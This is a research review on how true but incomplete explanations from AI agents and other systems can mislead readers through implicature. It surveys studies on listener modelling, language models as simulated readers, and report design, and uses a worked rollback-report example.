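In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used changed cases to test language models' explanations of their own answers. The models answered yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. In the human part of the study, 28 volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how the model would answer a related question. They predicted again after reading GPT-4's explanation.

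Language models wrote some of the related questions. Hong and Roth made the others by changing the original question in ways based on Grice's maxims:

| Change | Example | Accuracy without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a false assumption | Ask about a president of France instead of a king | 36% | 40% |
| Substitute a related word | "Car" becomes "sports car" | 76% | 80% |
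| Strengthen or weaken a quantity | "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?" | 82% | 84% |
| Add context | The possible pet is a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Questions written by language models | n/a | 53% | 53% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance. Participants' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of that increase may come from seeing each question a second time.

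Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations help users understand a model's behaviour, but their human data provide little support for this. Most of the evidence comes from language models acting as judges. The judges' accuracy rose by about 15 to 30 percentage points on average, but they agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time.

Participants' comments suggest that they did well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, and badly when it included a persuasive detail that had no bearing on that question. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

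The study does not isolate false implicatures, because Hong and Roth used the maxims to change the questions rather than the explanations. A wrong prediction could come from a false conclusion or from an explanation with too little information. A right prediction could come from knowing the correct answer and assuming GPT-4 would give it too. To isolate an implicature, researchers could compare two true explanations of the same answer, one of which leaves out a reason, and ask about a case where only that reason applies.

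### What human explainers do

People often state the kind of general criterion that helped Hong and Roth's participants. Berman examined 12 conversations about medical judgements, some between doctors and patients and others between doctors. Doctors usually gave either a specific fact or a general rule, and left the listener to work out the other. One doctor explained a recommended X-ray by saying that the patient's blood oxygen was "a bit lower than one would expect", which hints that unexpectedly low oxygen can indicate a lung problem. Another doctor relied almost entirely on rules to explain why a patient could not have a lung transplant. For example, the doctor said that transplants are rarely possible and are for other kinds of lung disease, and the patient had to infer that these rules applied to them.

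*Informing Design and Research Concerning Conversationally Explainable AI Systems* (Berman and Howes, 2026) found similar behaviour when people explained an AI's predictions. Seventy-four participants rated ten pieces of music, and simple statistical models estimated their personalities from the ratings. The participants then chatted in pairs. One person in each pair could see how the models had reached the other's results and had to explain them. Of the 35 resulting conversations, 13 included explanations of the predictions.

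Some explainers stated general patterns, for example that the model strongly linked openness to acoustic music. They also corrected false assumptions in questions. One participant, whose neuroticism score of −1.2 was below average, asked why he or she was neurotic. The explainer replied, "no, minus 1,2". If the explainer had only listed the factors behind the score, the answer could have been entirely true, but the participant would have taken it as confirmation of being neurotic.

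Berman and Howes report that earlier conversational systems for explaining AI rarely did either of these things. In his thesis, Berman adds that a comparison of three such systems found only one that corrected false assumptions, which was an earlier version of his own system. He also reports that a separate review of ten systems found none that did. CO-OP, the early question-answering program, could already correct false assumptions.

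However, human explainers are not always good examples to copy. One told a participant that their low openness score came from *not* preferring loud, high-energy music, when the model had inferred that they did prefer it. The explainer had probably misread a chart. The participant expressed some doubt about the music description but then wrote "ok, I see". A system that learned from this conversation and treated "I see" as a sign of success would learn to give false explanations.

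Explainers can also let listeners correct the assumptions made about them. *Explaining predictions with enthymematic counterfactuals* (Berman, Breitholtz and colleagues, 2022) sketches a system that does this for a rejected loan applicant. The system first suggests a higher income and a more qualified job. When the applicant says a better job is unlikely, it suggests a still higher income instead. When the applicant can't earn that much either, the system discloses its assumption that nobody can become younger and adds that the bank would have lent to someone five years younger. The applicant finds this useful because a younger partner might qualify.

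Feng and Tan give "decrease age by 2" as an example of a bad explanation for a loan applicant, and they are right for most applicants. The imagined conversation shows how such an assumption can be wrong for a particular person, and how the system could find out by asking. But the system has not been built, and the approach depends on users noticing wrong assumptions.

### When can a system guarantee that an inference is correct?

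A designer can restrict explanations to ones whose most likely implications are always true, rather than predict what each reader will conclude. Berman introduces the problem of true but misleading explanations with an imaginary bank that adds up the digits of each applicant's income and grants the loan if the total is even. Someone who earns €31,000 gets the loan, because 3 + 1 = 4. The bank tells every applicant that it based the decision on their income. This is true, but successful applicants will conclude that they earn enough and rejected ones that they earn too little. Berman calls the result an illusion of explanatory grounding, in which people think they share an understanding of the reasons when they do not.

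Berman's solution works for generalised linear models, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight, add up the results and convert the total into a prediction. In a tool that predicts how patients will feel after spinal surgery, the contribution of one feature is its weight β times the difference between the patient's value x and the average patient's value r:

contribution = β · (x − r)

Suppose a patient rates their back pain at 4, the average rating is 6 and the model's weight for back pain is −0.1. The contribution is −0.1 × (4 − 6) = +0.2, so the tool lists "relatively mild back pain" as a point in favour of surgery. A reader will probably infer that the patient has less pain than average, and that the model links milder pain to better results in general.

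Both inferences must be true. The tool uses the word "mild" only if x is below r, which makes the difference negative. It lists the feature as favourable only if the contribution is positive, so the weight must be negative too. The model applies the same weight to every patient, so milder pain always makes its prediction more favourable.

A neural network may treat mild pain as a good sign for one patient and a bad sign for another, depending on their other features. If a tool like LIME reports that mild pain raised the prediction for one patient, the reader may wrongly conclude that it does so in general. Participants in the interviews by Xuan and colleagues made the same mistake of treating one case as typical.

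The guarantee does not stop readers from thinking that the listed factors are the only ones, although the tool has a "show more" button that hints at others. It also does not stop them from mistaking a pattern in the model for a fact about patients. If the severity and duration of pain are correlated, the model may give one of them a weight with the wrong sign. Berman therefore prefers "the model associates milder back pain with a better result" to "patients with milder back pain do better".

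Four orthopaedic surgeons, one of them a collaborator on the research, tried the tool and were asked to explain a prediction to an imaginary patient. One wrote an answer that matched how the model worked. Two others were unsure how to explain where the predictions came from, and one asked whether to say that they were based on previous patients who had answered the questionnaire similarly. That would have been wrong, because the model learns its weights from all patients with the same diagnosis. Berman's proof covers inferences about back pain and other features, but not about where the predictions come from. The misunderstanding emerged only because the surgeons were asked to explain in their own words. Berman then added a note to the tool about which patients the predictions were based on.

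## Can a language model stand in for the human listener?

Berman asked the surgeons to put explanations in their own words. A system that writes hundreds of explanations a day cannot have people do this for each one, but it could test its drafts on a language model that acts as the reader.

A written RSA model cannot easily do this job, because a designer has to list its worlds and alternatives in advance. The rollback example allowed three reports and three possible situations. In free text, the agent could describe the same night in thousands of ways, and the engineer could draw conclusions that no designer had listed, such as that the new hire was careless. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) describes three ways to produce these lists. Researchers can write them by hand, collect them from people in separate, expensive experiments, or ask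 a language model for them.

### Draft, predict, compare, revise

With language models, a system can apply the basic method of predicting and checking conclusions to free text. This generate-and-check procedure has four steps:

1. **Draft.** A language model writes several explanations from the record of what happened.
2. **Predict.** A listener model reads one draft, along with whatever the engineer already knows, and states what it concludes.
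3. **Compare.** The program checks each conclusion against the record.
4. **Keep or revise.** If none of the conclusions is false, the draft survives. Otherwise the program changes the wording and returns to step 2.

If several drafts survive, the program picks the most useful one.

The listener model must not have access to the record in step 2. If it does, its input will include the security alert, and it won't make the engineer's mistake. In step 3, some conclusions can't be checked against the record, such as that the new hire was careless, so the designer has to decide whether the agent may leave readers with such beliefs.

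### Recovering the facts from the text

An early version of the procedure used a second neural network as the reader. Shen, Fried and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatically Informative Text Generation*, had one network write restaurant descriptions from lists of facts, while another tried to recover the list from each description. The system then ranked the candidate descriptions by a combined score:

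score(o) = L(i | o)^λ · S(o | i)^(1 − λ)

Here i is the list of facts and o is a description. S is the probability that the writer gives the description, L is the probability that the reader gives the correct list, and λ sets how much weight L gets.

One list described a cheap, family-friendly coffee shop by the river that served English food and had a top customer rating. The writer alone left out the food, price and rating, but adding the reader led the system to include all three. Across the test set, this raised the score for overlap with human descriptions (BLEU, from 0 to 100) from 66.5 to 68.6. Combining two writers instead lowered the score to 65.9, so the improvement did not come simply from using two networks. Gains on news summaries were smaller.

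This method can penalise a misleading omission. Suppose the writer gives the short report, "latency", a probability of 0.6 and the full report 0.1, because short reports are more common. The reader recovers the true causes with probability 0.05 from the short report and 0.9 from the full one. With λ = 0.5, the short report scores about 0.17 and the full report about 0.30. The short report scores higher only if λ is below about 0.38.

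But the reader could only fill in a fixed set of facts, so although it might fail to recover the price of a meal, it could not represent the belief that a family-friendly café must be noisy. General-purpose language models have since replaced such readers in many systems because they can express a conclusion in words and need no special training for each kind of text. Abdulhai and colleagues used one to estimate a buyer's beliefs, and Zhou and colleagues used one to turn directions into a plan.

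### Language models inside an explicit model

In three case studies, Tsvilodub and colleagues tested a framework that splits the work of inferring what a text implies between language models and ordinary program code. The language models propose alternatives or interpretations and judge them, and the code applies fixed rules to the results. A designer could also simply ask a language model what the text implies.

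In the first, GPT-3.5 had to write a description that distinguished a scene from up to eight similar ones. The program followed a version of Dale and Reiter's incremental algorithm. The language model proposed descriptions, then judged whether each was also true of the other scenes. If none singled out the target, the program kept the most distinctive ones and asked for more detail, for up to five rounds. With four or eight other scenes, the final descriptions were more distinctive than those from a single prompt. However, the model judged its own descriptions poorly, and the program sometimes kept adding detail to a description that already singled out the target, according to a human annotator.

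The second study covered odd wording, such as "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die". Avoiding the word "killed" suggests that Bart did not kill the sheriff in the usual way. Bergen and colleagues proved that basic RSA cannot predict this kind of inference. In the new program, the language model generated ordinary descriptions of each possible situation, and the program ruled out a situation if its descriptions were simpler than the speaker's sentence.

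Across 15 stories, the program chose the unusual situation for about 80% of the odd sentences, while a single prompt to the same language model almost never did. But the single prompt was nearly always right about ordinary sentences, and the program was right about only 80% of them. The program was better at finding implicatures, but this was partly offset because it also found some that were not there.

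The third study took on Grice's maxims. In one story, Betsy is asked how Alex's performance at a talent show went, and she replies, "Alex sang a song." She gives so little information that she is probably hinting that the performance was dull. The program interprets such replies as follows:

1. It splits the maxims into nine assumptions, such as that the answer is relevant, and asks the language model whether to doubt each one.
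2. It selects the most plausible violation.
3. It asks for four interpretations that would explain this violation.
4. It matches each interpretation to one of four multiple-choice answers and takes a majority vote.

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the program with 285 people on 24 new stories, each with five possible replies. They also used an existing set of 20 stories. With GPT-3.5-turbo and the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the program was more accurate than a single prompt, and its answers were distributed more like people's. With GPT-4o, the single prompt did as well as the program. Dividing up the reasoning may therefore matter less as language models improve.

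On the new stories, the GPT-4o version also appeared to choose the implied meaning more often than people did. Although this would be a success on a comprehension test, it is an error in a simulated listener, because some engineers will take a report literally and a model that always chooses the implied meaning will not predict what they conclude.

### When every maxim looks broken

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested the first step separately by asking 91 people whether a reply violated a particular assumption. People usually said no, but GPT-3.5-turbo's answer was almost always yes. Even for plain replies designed to break no maxim, fewer than 10% of its answers were no. Wording may explain part of this gap, since the model's prompt was about whether to *doubt* the assumption, and its answers were sensitive to such changes. Still, a checker that added a caveat for every reported violation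 would make the agent's reports unreadable.

The false alarms did less damage in the full program, which used only the most plausible violation. The maxims themselves contributed little, since accuracy fell only slightly on average when the researchers removed them and just asked for interpretations. Even irrelevant assumptions, such as that the reply "is relevant to building a house", gave better results overall than a single prompt. Most of the benefit seems to have come from proposing several interpretations before choosing one. This is a reason to ask a simulated engineer what it concludes from a report, rather than which maxim the report breaks.

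In another test, 108 people rated the model's proposed interpretations about as natural as the intended interpretations that the researchers had written, and about 11 points out of 100 higher than the researchers' deliberately incorrect ones. The paper's main text reverses the second comparison. Most of the 11-point advantage came from the plain replies. For replies that said too much, people rated the literal reading 12 points higher than the model's proposals. These ratings are weak evidence because the analysis included the 83% of participants who failed a strict attention check.

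### How well do current models recover implied meaning?

In 2022, many language models struggled with even simple implicatures. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested them on 600 indirect answers that meant yes or no. For example, "I wore gloves" means no when the question is "Did you leave fingerprints?" Without instruction training or examples, models scored about 60% at best, compared with 50% for guessing. People averaged 86%, and in a later version of the study GPT-4 matched them when it reasoned step by step.

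More recent tests use harder material. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested models up to GPT-5.4 on 271 implicatures. The best model differs from row to row:

| Source of the implicature | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some", suggesting "not all" | 100% | 100% |
| Implied causal links in news articles | 90% | 94% |
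| Invented two-line conversations | 91% | 81% |
| Real telephone conversations | 78% | 60% |

Real conversations were the hardest. Of the leading models compared, only Llama 3.3 70B did better than chance on them. The exact size of the gap between models and people is uncertain because there were just 50 such items and the two columns define success differently. A model succeeded if it rated the implied belief as more likely than not, while people succeeded if their average rating was above zero after the researchers adjusted for how each person used the scale.

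High scores can also be misleading. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 100% on "some" even when they did not see the sentence containing it. They already expected "not all", so a correct answer did not show that they had inferred anything from the speaker's words. An explaining system can allow for this by asking the simulated engineer for its beliefs before and after it reads the report. If the engineer was already 80% sure that latency was the only cause, the report did not create that belief, though it may still need correcting.

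Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tested what happens when a speaker cancels an implicature, which matters for blocking. On the real conversations, people both recognised the implicature and lowered their belief in it after the cancellation in 72% of cases, compared with 40% for the best model. Explicit denials helped, but most models still missed some. If a simulated engineer still believes that latency was the only cause after reading "that was not the only reason", the program will keep revising a report that already works.

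GPT-5.4 was better at keeping a belief than at changing it. After an irrelevant remark, it kept its view in 96% of the real conversations, but it updated correctly in only 32% when the new remark strengthened or cancelled the implicature. Part of this gap may come from the measurement, because the researchers estimated the model's confidence from ten answers. They could miss small changes, and if the model affirmed a belief all ten times, its measured confidence could not rise further.

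### Reading too much into a remark

Other errors go in the opposite direction. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model was given a question, a short description of the situation and five possible implied meanings. On 400 difficult items, the models scored between 45% and 67%, compared with 88% for people.

The models often chose a meaning that was possible but stronger than the situation justified. In one item, a younger sibling is struggling with heavy groceries, and an older one confidently asks whether to carry some. People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent with a sheepish expression asks a child to turn the music down, and a model focused on the expression and interpreted the request as an apology.

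The comparison exaggerates the difference between models and people. Arai and Ren kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed, which favours a high human score, and then chose many of the 400 because people disagreed with GPT-4o's original answer. On the full set of 819, GPT-4o scored 82%. But the kinds of mistake still matter for explanations. A listener model that interprets an offer of help as an insult might also interpret "the new hire's release" as blaming the new hire, when an engineer would take the phrase only as identifying the release.

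Better prompts can reduce these errors. Arai and Ren told models to avoid overly strong interpretations, assume good intentions and consider the evidence in order. On the full set, this kind of prompting raised the score of the small model GPT-5 nano from 41% to 73%, but it made little difference to larger models. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, added a summary of Grice's theory to the prompt and improved scores by up to 9.6 percentage points. With the summary, GPT-4o did better than people, though all the models in that study are now old.

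These tests mostly measure how well a model works out what the speaker *meant*. That is useful when the model is the listener, and in *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), people preferred responses that took their implied meaning into account. But an explaining system has to predict what a reader will conclude, including things the speaker never meant. The agent did not mean to suggest that latency was the only cause, so a model could score perfectly on intended meanings and still miss this conclusion. A better test would compare the model's predictions with what engineers believe after reading reports.

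### Needless caveats and missed falsehoods

A simulated listener that finds too many implicatures will make the agent add caveats for conclusions nobody would draw, and one that finds too few will let misleading reports through. Running the listener several times on each draft can reduce one of these errors, but the result depends on how the program combines the readings.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 10 of 100 draft reports would mislead engineers. On each reading, the simulated listener detects 60% of these, but also predicts a false conclusion for 30% of the harmless reports. If its errors are independent from one reading to the next, the expected results are:

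| When the program revises a report | Misleading reports caught, out of 10 | Harmless reports revised, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| One reading finds a problem | 6.0 | 27 |
| At least three of five readings find one | 6.8 | 15 |
| Any of five readings finds one | 9.9 | 75 |

A majority vote mainly removes needless caveats. Revising after any warning catches nearly every misleading report, but also changes most of the harmless ones. The better rule depends on how serious a false belief would be and how much extra text the engineer will tolerate. Needless caveats also carry risks. Kravtchenko and Demberg found that people look for a reason behind unneeded remarks, so an engineer told that "the database was not involved" may start to wonder about the database.

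The table's figures are optimistic because a language model's errors are not independent. If the model misses the same four misleading reports every time, five readings will catch no more than a single reading would.

### Can a system check its own drafts?

The same problem arises when one language model writes the report and also stands in for the engineer who reads it. If the model fails to predict, when writing, that leaving out the alert would mislead anyone, it may make the same mistake when standing in for the engineer.

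*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared 14 models as writers and judges on the same items. One task used questions with false assumptions, like "How old is the current king of France?" A good answer points out that France has no king. As judges, the models decided whether an answer accepted or rejected the false assumption.

On one set of these questions, GPT-4o answered well in 97% of the cases it judged correctly, but in only 3% of those it misjudged. On a second set, the figures were 61% and 5%. GPT-4o therefore tended to fail as a writer and as a judge on the same questions. This is a serious problem for a system that checks its own answers, because its checks are least reliable on the questions it is most likely to answer badly.

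By contrast, Llama 3 8B was a moderately accurate judge but a poor writer, and it wrote good answers more often on questions it had misjudged than on those it had judged correctly. On another task, the models had to choose between words such as "the" and "a" to fit what the listener already knew. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly every time, but were 14 and 18 percentage points less accurate when they judged finished sentences. A model that writes well may still judge poorly, so a designer has to test the two roles separately.

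None of these tasks involved implicatures, so they are only indirect evidence about misleading explanations. Sieker and Zarrieß did not test whether one model can reliably detect another's mistakes. Using a different model for the listener than for the writer might help, but models trained on similar text could still miss the same mistakes. A designer could measure this by giving both models reports known to have misled engineers and counting how many of the writer's mistakes the listener detects.

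## What happens when the listener model is wrong?

Hand-written rules, RSA formulas and simulated readers can all mispredict what the listener will conclude. An agent that acts on a bad prediction may leave out a fact the engineer needed, or add a caveat that suggests a new false conclusion. The harm depends on what the listener model got wrong and whether anyone notices before the next release.

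### Five things to get wrong about an engineer

The agent can misjudge what the engineer already believes. Suppose the engineer thinks the security scanner stops suspicious releases before they go live, but it only sends alerts afterwards. The agent expects "latency" to leave the engineer wondering about security, but the engineer has already ruled security out. Zukerman and Litman, in *Natural Language Processing and User Modeling*, note that many early text generators assumed a user's beliefs were a subset of the system's own. Such a model can represent an engineer who has never heard of the scanner, but not one who is mistaken about how it works.

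The agent can also be wrong about what the engineer thinks it could have said instead. In one of Tsvilodub and colleagues' test stories, a friend asks Betsy how Alex performed at a talent show, and she replies, "Danny's performance was excellent." The expected interpretation is that she doesn't want to talk about Alex. But if Betsy had arrived late and seen only Danny, she would have had nothing to say about Alex and might not realise that her answer sounded evasive. An agent whose alerts have room for only one cause is in a similar position. An engineer who knows about the limit will infer less from "latency" than one who thinks the agent could have named both causes.

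Sometimes the agent answers a question the engineer did not mean to ask. An engineer who asks "Why did you roll back?" may want to know why the agent didn't just switch off the new feature. The agent thinks the engineer is asking why it did anything at all, and answers, "Because the latency test failed." The engineer concludes that switching off the feature would not have fixed the latency. It would have, but the agent did not have permission to switch it off.

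An agent may expect the engineer to infer too much or too little. If it reports only that "this release went to the payment service", it relies on the engineer to remember that payments have a stricter latency limit and to infer that the release broke it. An engineer who takes the sentence literally may think the agent rolls back everything sent to that service. An agent that expects the engineer to read "latency" literally will not foresee that the engineer also draws a conclusion from the missing security alert.

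The remaining mistake is about how much the listener trusts the reports. Suppose the agent's first two hundred reports were thorough, and then the company changed the agent's settings to make its reports shorter. The engineer still takes each omission to mean there was nothing to mention.

### When the engineer infers more than expected

The release example shows how much harm a small error in one number can do. Both causes are real, so checking both is worth 0.5 and fixing latency alone is worth −4. The engineer will fix latency alone only if more than 90% sure that it was the only cause. An agent that assumes α = 1 predicts that the short report will leave the engineer 80% sure, so it predicts no benefit from a longer one.

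But this engineer reasons at α = 4, perhaps because the agent's earlier reports were so thorough. The short report leaves the engineer about 95% sure that latency was the only cause, so the engineer fixes only that, releases the new version and gets a reward of −4. The agent understood the decision and the rewards, and its only mistake was misjudging how much the engineer would infer from an omission.

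If the agent does not know which kind of engineer will read the report, it can allow for both. Let q be the share of readers who reason at α = 4, and let c be the extra cost of the full report. The average values are:

short report: (1 − q) · 0.5 + q · (−4) = 0.5 − 4.5q

full report: 0.5 − c

The short report therefore pays only when 4.5q is less than c.

| Extra cost of the full report | The short report pays only if the share reasoning at α = 4 is below |
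|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 44% |

The opposite mistake does much less harm. An agent that wrongly expects everyone to reason at α = 4 gives the full report to people who would have checked both anyway, and loses only c each time. Unless the penalty for extra words is very large, an agent that is unsure about α should choose a high estimate.

The agent also has to predict each kind of reader's action separately and then average the results, instead of averaging the readers' beliefs first. Suppose half the readers are 80% sure that latency was the only cause and half are 95% sure. Their average belief is 87.5%, which is below the 90% threshold, so an agent that planned for the average reader would predict that everyone checks both. But the readers who are 95% sure would not check both, and they would lose 4.5 each compared with doing so.

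### Simulated speakers and listeners that do not match

*Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) simulates what happens when a speaker expects the wrong amount of reasoning from the listener. In its game, a listener sees several pictures of coloured shapes and must pick the one the speaker means. The speaker can name the colour, the shape or both, with a penalty for each word. The simulations compare an informative speaker with an anticipating speaker.

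The anticipating speaker relies on the listener to resolve ambiguities, so it uses fewer words. With five pictures, its messages averaged 1.09 words, compared with 1.24 for the informative speaker. Naszádi and colleagues expected communication to work best when the speaker's assumptions matched the listener. They took a listener that had learned the words from earlier games and tested it with and without reasoning about the speaker:

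| Share of pictures identified correctly | Informative speaker | Anticipating speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | 85.5% | 80.5% |
| Pragmatic listener | 85.6% | 81.2% |

Matching helped a little, since the pragmatic listener understood the anticipating speaker slightly better than the literal listener did. But both listeners did 4 or 5 points better with the wordier speaker, even though that speaker chose its words for a literal listener. This happened because the simulated listener had not learned the words perfectly. A listener who is unsure what "red" looks like benefits from hearing "red square". The anticipating speaker chose its words for a listener who knew the vocabulary perfectly, so it cut words that this listener needed.

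Listeners also learned words better from the wordier, informative speaker. Pragmatic listeners later scored 84.8% after learning from the informative speaker and 83.2% after learning from the anticipating speaker. Literal listeners scored 80.7% and 79.1%, respectively. If engineers learn what an agent's phrases mean by reading its reports, terse early reports may leave them worse at understanding later ones.

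The simulations used six colours, five shapes and no human participants. They measured whether the listener found the right picture, not whether an omission created a false belief. Expecting too much reasoning from a listener causes problems in these games, while expecting too little causes them in the release example, because the engineer's own reasoning produces the mistake. Being more explicit helps in both cases, so it is a sensible default when the agent doesn't know its reader.

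### How far does the reader trust the agent?

The value of α describes how carefully a listener thinks the speaker chooses words. Mayn and colleagues suggest another way to represent this, in which the listener is unsure whether the speaker always picks the best message or just picks true messages at random. Their weight λ is the listener's confidence that the speaker is careful:

S(u | w) = λ · S_careful(u | w) + (1 − λ) · S_random(u | w)

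In the rollback example, suppose the full report carries no extra penalty. When both causes are real, a careful agent always names both, while a random one says only "latency" a third of the time. After hearing "latency", the engineer's probability that it was the only cause is 3 / (4 − λ). This is 75% for an engineer who thinks the agent picks reports at random (λ = 0), 86% at λ = 0.5, and 100% for one who trusts the agent completely (λ = 1). At λ = 2/3 it reaches 90% and the engineer stops checking security, so a short report that omits a real security problem becomes dangerous.

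People interpret words differently depending on who is speaking. When someone says "the tall glass", listeners normally start looking for a glass next to a shorter one. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment by Grodner and Sedivy in which listeners showed no sign of this inference for one of two speakers. According to Mayn and colleagues, the experimenters had told listeners that this speaker had an impairment that caused language and social problems. Later studies found the same effect when listeners saw enough examples of a speaker using such words carelessly. In another experiment that Mayn and colleagues cite, people interpreted prices and times more exactly when a "nerdy" character stated them than when a "chill" one did. An engineer may likewise read "response times passed 300 milliseconds" as an exact limit because a computer wrote it.

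An agent cannot reliably infer how people will interpret its messages from how capable they say it is. In *Capable but not cooperative?*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024) ran their reference game with 40 people who believed that ChatGPT had sent the messages. Participants gave the object favoured by reasoning about alternatives an average of 60 points out of 100, compared with 71 in the earlier experiment with an adult sender. Eleven explained that reasoning correctly, and 20 said they had guessed. Yet most participants later rated ChatGPT as very capable of choosing the best message, including people who had interpreted its messages literally.

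Part of this gap may come from the questionnaire, because the researchers explained the right answer before asking whether ChatGPT could find it. Participants also had little experience with ChatGPT. But the result supports a distinction between thinking that a machine *can* choose its words carefully and expecting that it *has*. It also lends some support to Feng and Tan's worry about readers who know that a machine wrote the explanation.

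In the newer drone experiment, by contrast, participants readily filled in what an AI assistant's shortened alerts left out, though they didn't rate that assistant as more competent or trustworthy than the one that gave full alerts. Das and colleagues think the results differed because the shared briefing made the participant and the assistant partners. A company that introduces its agent as a teammate may therefore lead engineers to read more into what the agent leaves out, even if their opinion of its abilities stays the same.

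### Why the agent may never find out

An agent that wrongly predicts what a listener will conclude often gets no sign of its mistake. An engineer who is 50% sure that latency was the only cause and one who is 85% sure will both check security, so the agent can't tell which belief an engineer holds by watching what they do. If an engineer skips the check, the failure may come days later, and people may not trace it back to the one clause missing from the report. Every short report that happens to do no harm also looks like evidence that short reports are safe.

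Listeners can change their minds about a speaker without their choices showing it. In *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence*, Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues had 96 people each play a reference game with two partners. One partner chose messages carefully, and the other picked true messages at random. After every choice, participants found out which object their partner had meant. With both partners, they mostly kept choosing the object that reasoning favoured. But their confidence rose over time with the careful partner and fell with the random one.

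Keeping the same choice was sensible because the object favoured by reasoning was correct in two-thirds of the ambiguous trials, even when the partner picked messages at random. But a partner who saw only the choices would have missed the drop in confidence. To learn how firmly an engineer believes something, an agent has to ask, or watch a decision that depends on how confident the engineer is.

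In ordinary conversation, people catch many misunderstandings as they arise. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites research that found someone stops to sort out a problem about once every 1.4 minutes. The review also cites a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie, which found that people were less likely to stop when they knew they were talking to an artificial agent. That study predates modern language models, so the difference may have changed. But an engineer reading a written report has even less opportunity to interrupt.

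Passing a message along makes errors harder to catch. Abbaschian imagines a head of state who asks an AI assistant to write to a defence ministry, without saying whether the ministry should prepare for an action or carry it out. The assistant picks the more serious reading. The ministry's own AI system then takes the letter as an order, and the minister takes the plain wording of that system's summary as a sign of urgency. Nobody has a reason to ask what the head of state meant. A rollback report can become misleading in the same way if another agent shortens "latency, among other causes" to "latency" in a weekly summary. The first agent's prediction about its reader would then be useless, because the final reader never saw the original wording.

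### A caveat can create the suspicion it denies

A wrong listener model, such as a language model that predicts too many implicatures, can also make an agent say too much. If the agent adds "The database was not involved" for an engineer who had never suspected the database, the engineer may conclude that the database has been having problems lately.

Bayes' rule shows how strong this effect could be. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the engineer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of recent database trouble. The engineer expects the agent to mention the database in 50% of reports if there has been trouble, and in 5% if there hasn't. After reading the caveat, the engineer's probability of recent trouble is:

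(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53%

The caveat is true, and it stops the engineer from blaming the database for this rollback. But it also raises the engineer's belief in a different falsehood from 10% to 53%. The agent's listener model would not predict this increase if it represented the caveat only as a correction and left out what a reader would infer from the caveat's presence.

The effect disappears if the agent mentions the database in every report, because the mention is then no longer evidence of trouble. A fixed form with a line for each system would do this, but engineers may stop reading lines that almost always say "not involved".

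Kravtchenko and Demberg's experiments support the general mechanism, but they tested needless remarks about routine events, not denials, so the size of the effect for a needless caveat is unknown.

### Writing for several kinds of reader

*Considering Explanation Failure during Content Planning* (Zukerman and McConachy, 1995) describes a planner designed to allow for uncertainty about the reader. The planner uses five models of a student: excellent, good, average, mediocre and weak. Each model specifies the student's beliefs, typical inferences and tolerance for long texts. The planner assigns each model a probability, which can represent either uncertainty about a single student or the mix of students in a class.

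The program looked for the set of statements that left students with the smallest total shortfall in what they should believe:

shortfall = Σ P(M) · Σ importance(p) · gap(p, M)

The outer sum runs over the student models M, and the inner sum over the facts p that the text should convey. The gap is how far a student of type M falls short of the intended degree of belief in p, or zero if the student is convinced enough. Zukerman and McConachy also limited the text's length, the amount of material students already knew, and how much students would have to change their beliefs. They loosened these limits for the less probable types of student.

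Their example is a lesson on photosynthesis for a fairly weak student. Without a length limit, the program writes ten sentences. One explains that chlorophyll absorbs light, and the next prevents the false conclusion that it absorbs green light too. With the limit, six short sentences remain, which lead to the point that plants produce more oxygen than they consume. The program can omit the warning about green light because it also omits the statement about chlorophyll that could cause the mistake. But the short version mentions only oxygen as a product of photosynthesis, and a student who assumes that it lists every product would wrongly conclude that there are no others.

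Zukerman and McConachy compared two ways to make sure that students learned enough. One limited the average shortfall across all types of student. The other required each type to reach its own standard, for example half of the intended knowledge for a weak student and 90% for an excellent one. Under the average limit, the program largely ignored rare types, while the separate standards forced it to write for them too. Users could also have the program disregard the weakest students, which made the text shorter, or the strongest, which let it explain more without boring anyone.

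The same choice arises for the rollback report. Suppose 5% of engineers reason at α = 4 and the full report costs an extra 0.3:

| Rule | Short report | Full report | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average result | 0.275 | 0.2 | Short |
| Best result for the worst-off reader | −4 | 0.2 | Full |

The average rule saves most readers a little reading but results in a serious failure for one in twenty. That may be reasonable when the damage is small and falls on the person who benefits from the shorter reports. It is harder to defend if a missed security problem harms customers who never see a report.

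Planning for the worst case also has a weakness, because the result depends on which readers are on the list. If the list includes someone who becomes suspicious whenever the agent denies anything, the rule may forbid a caveat that everyone else needs. With enough odd readers on the list, no report is acceptable. Zukerman and McConachy had a similar problem when all five types of student were equally likely. Familiar facts bored the strong students and long texts bored the weak ones, so the only text that bored neither group contained very little information. Their program then gave priority to the weaker students, following normal teaching practice. Their paper *Generating Discourse Across Several User Models*, also from 1995, describes another solution, which is to split the material into smaller pieces.

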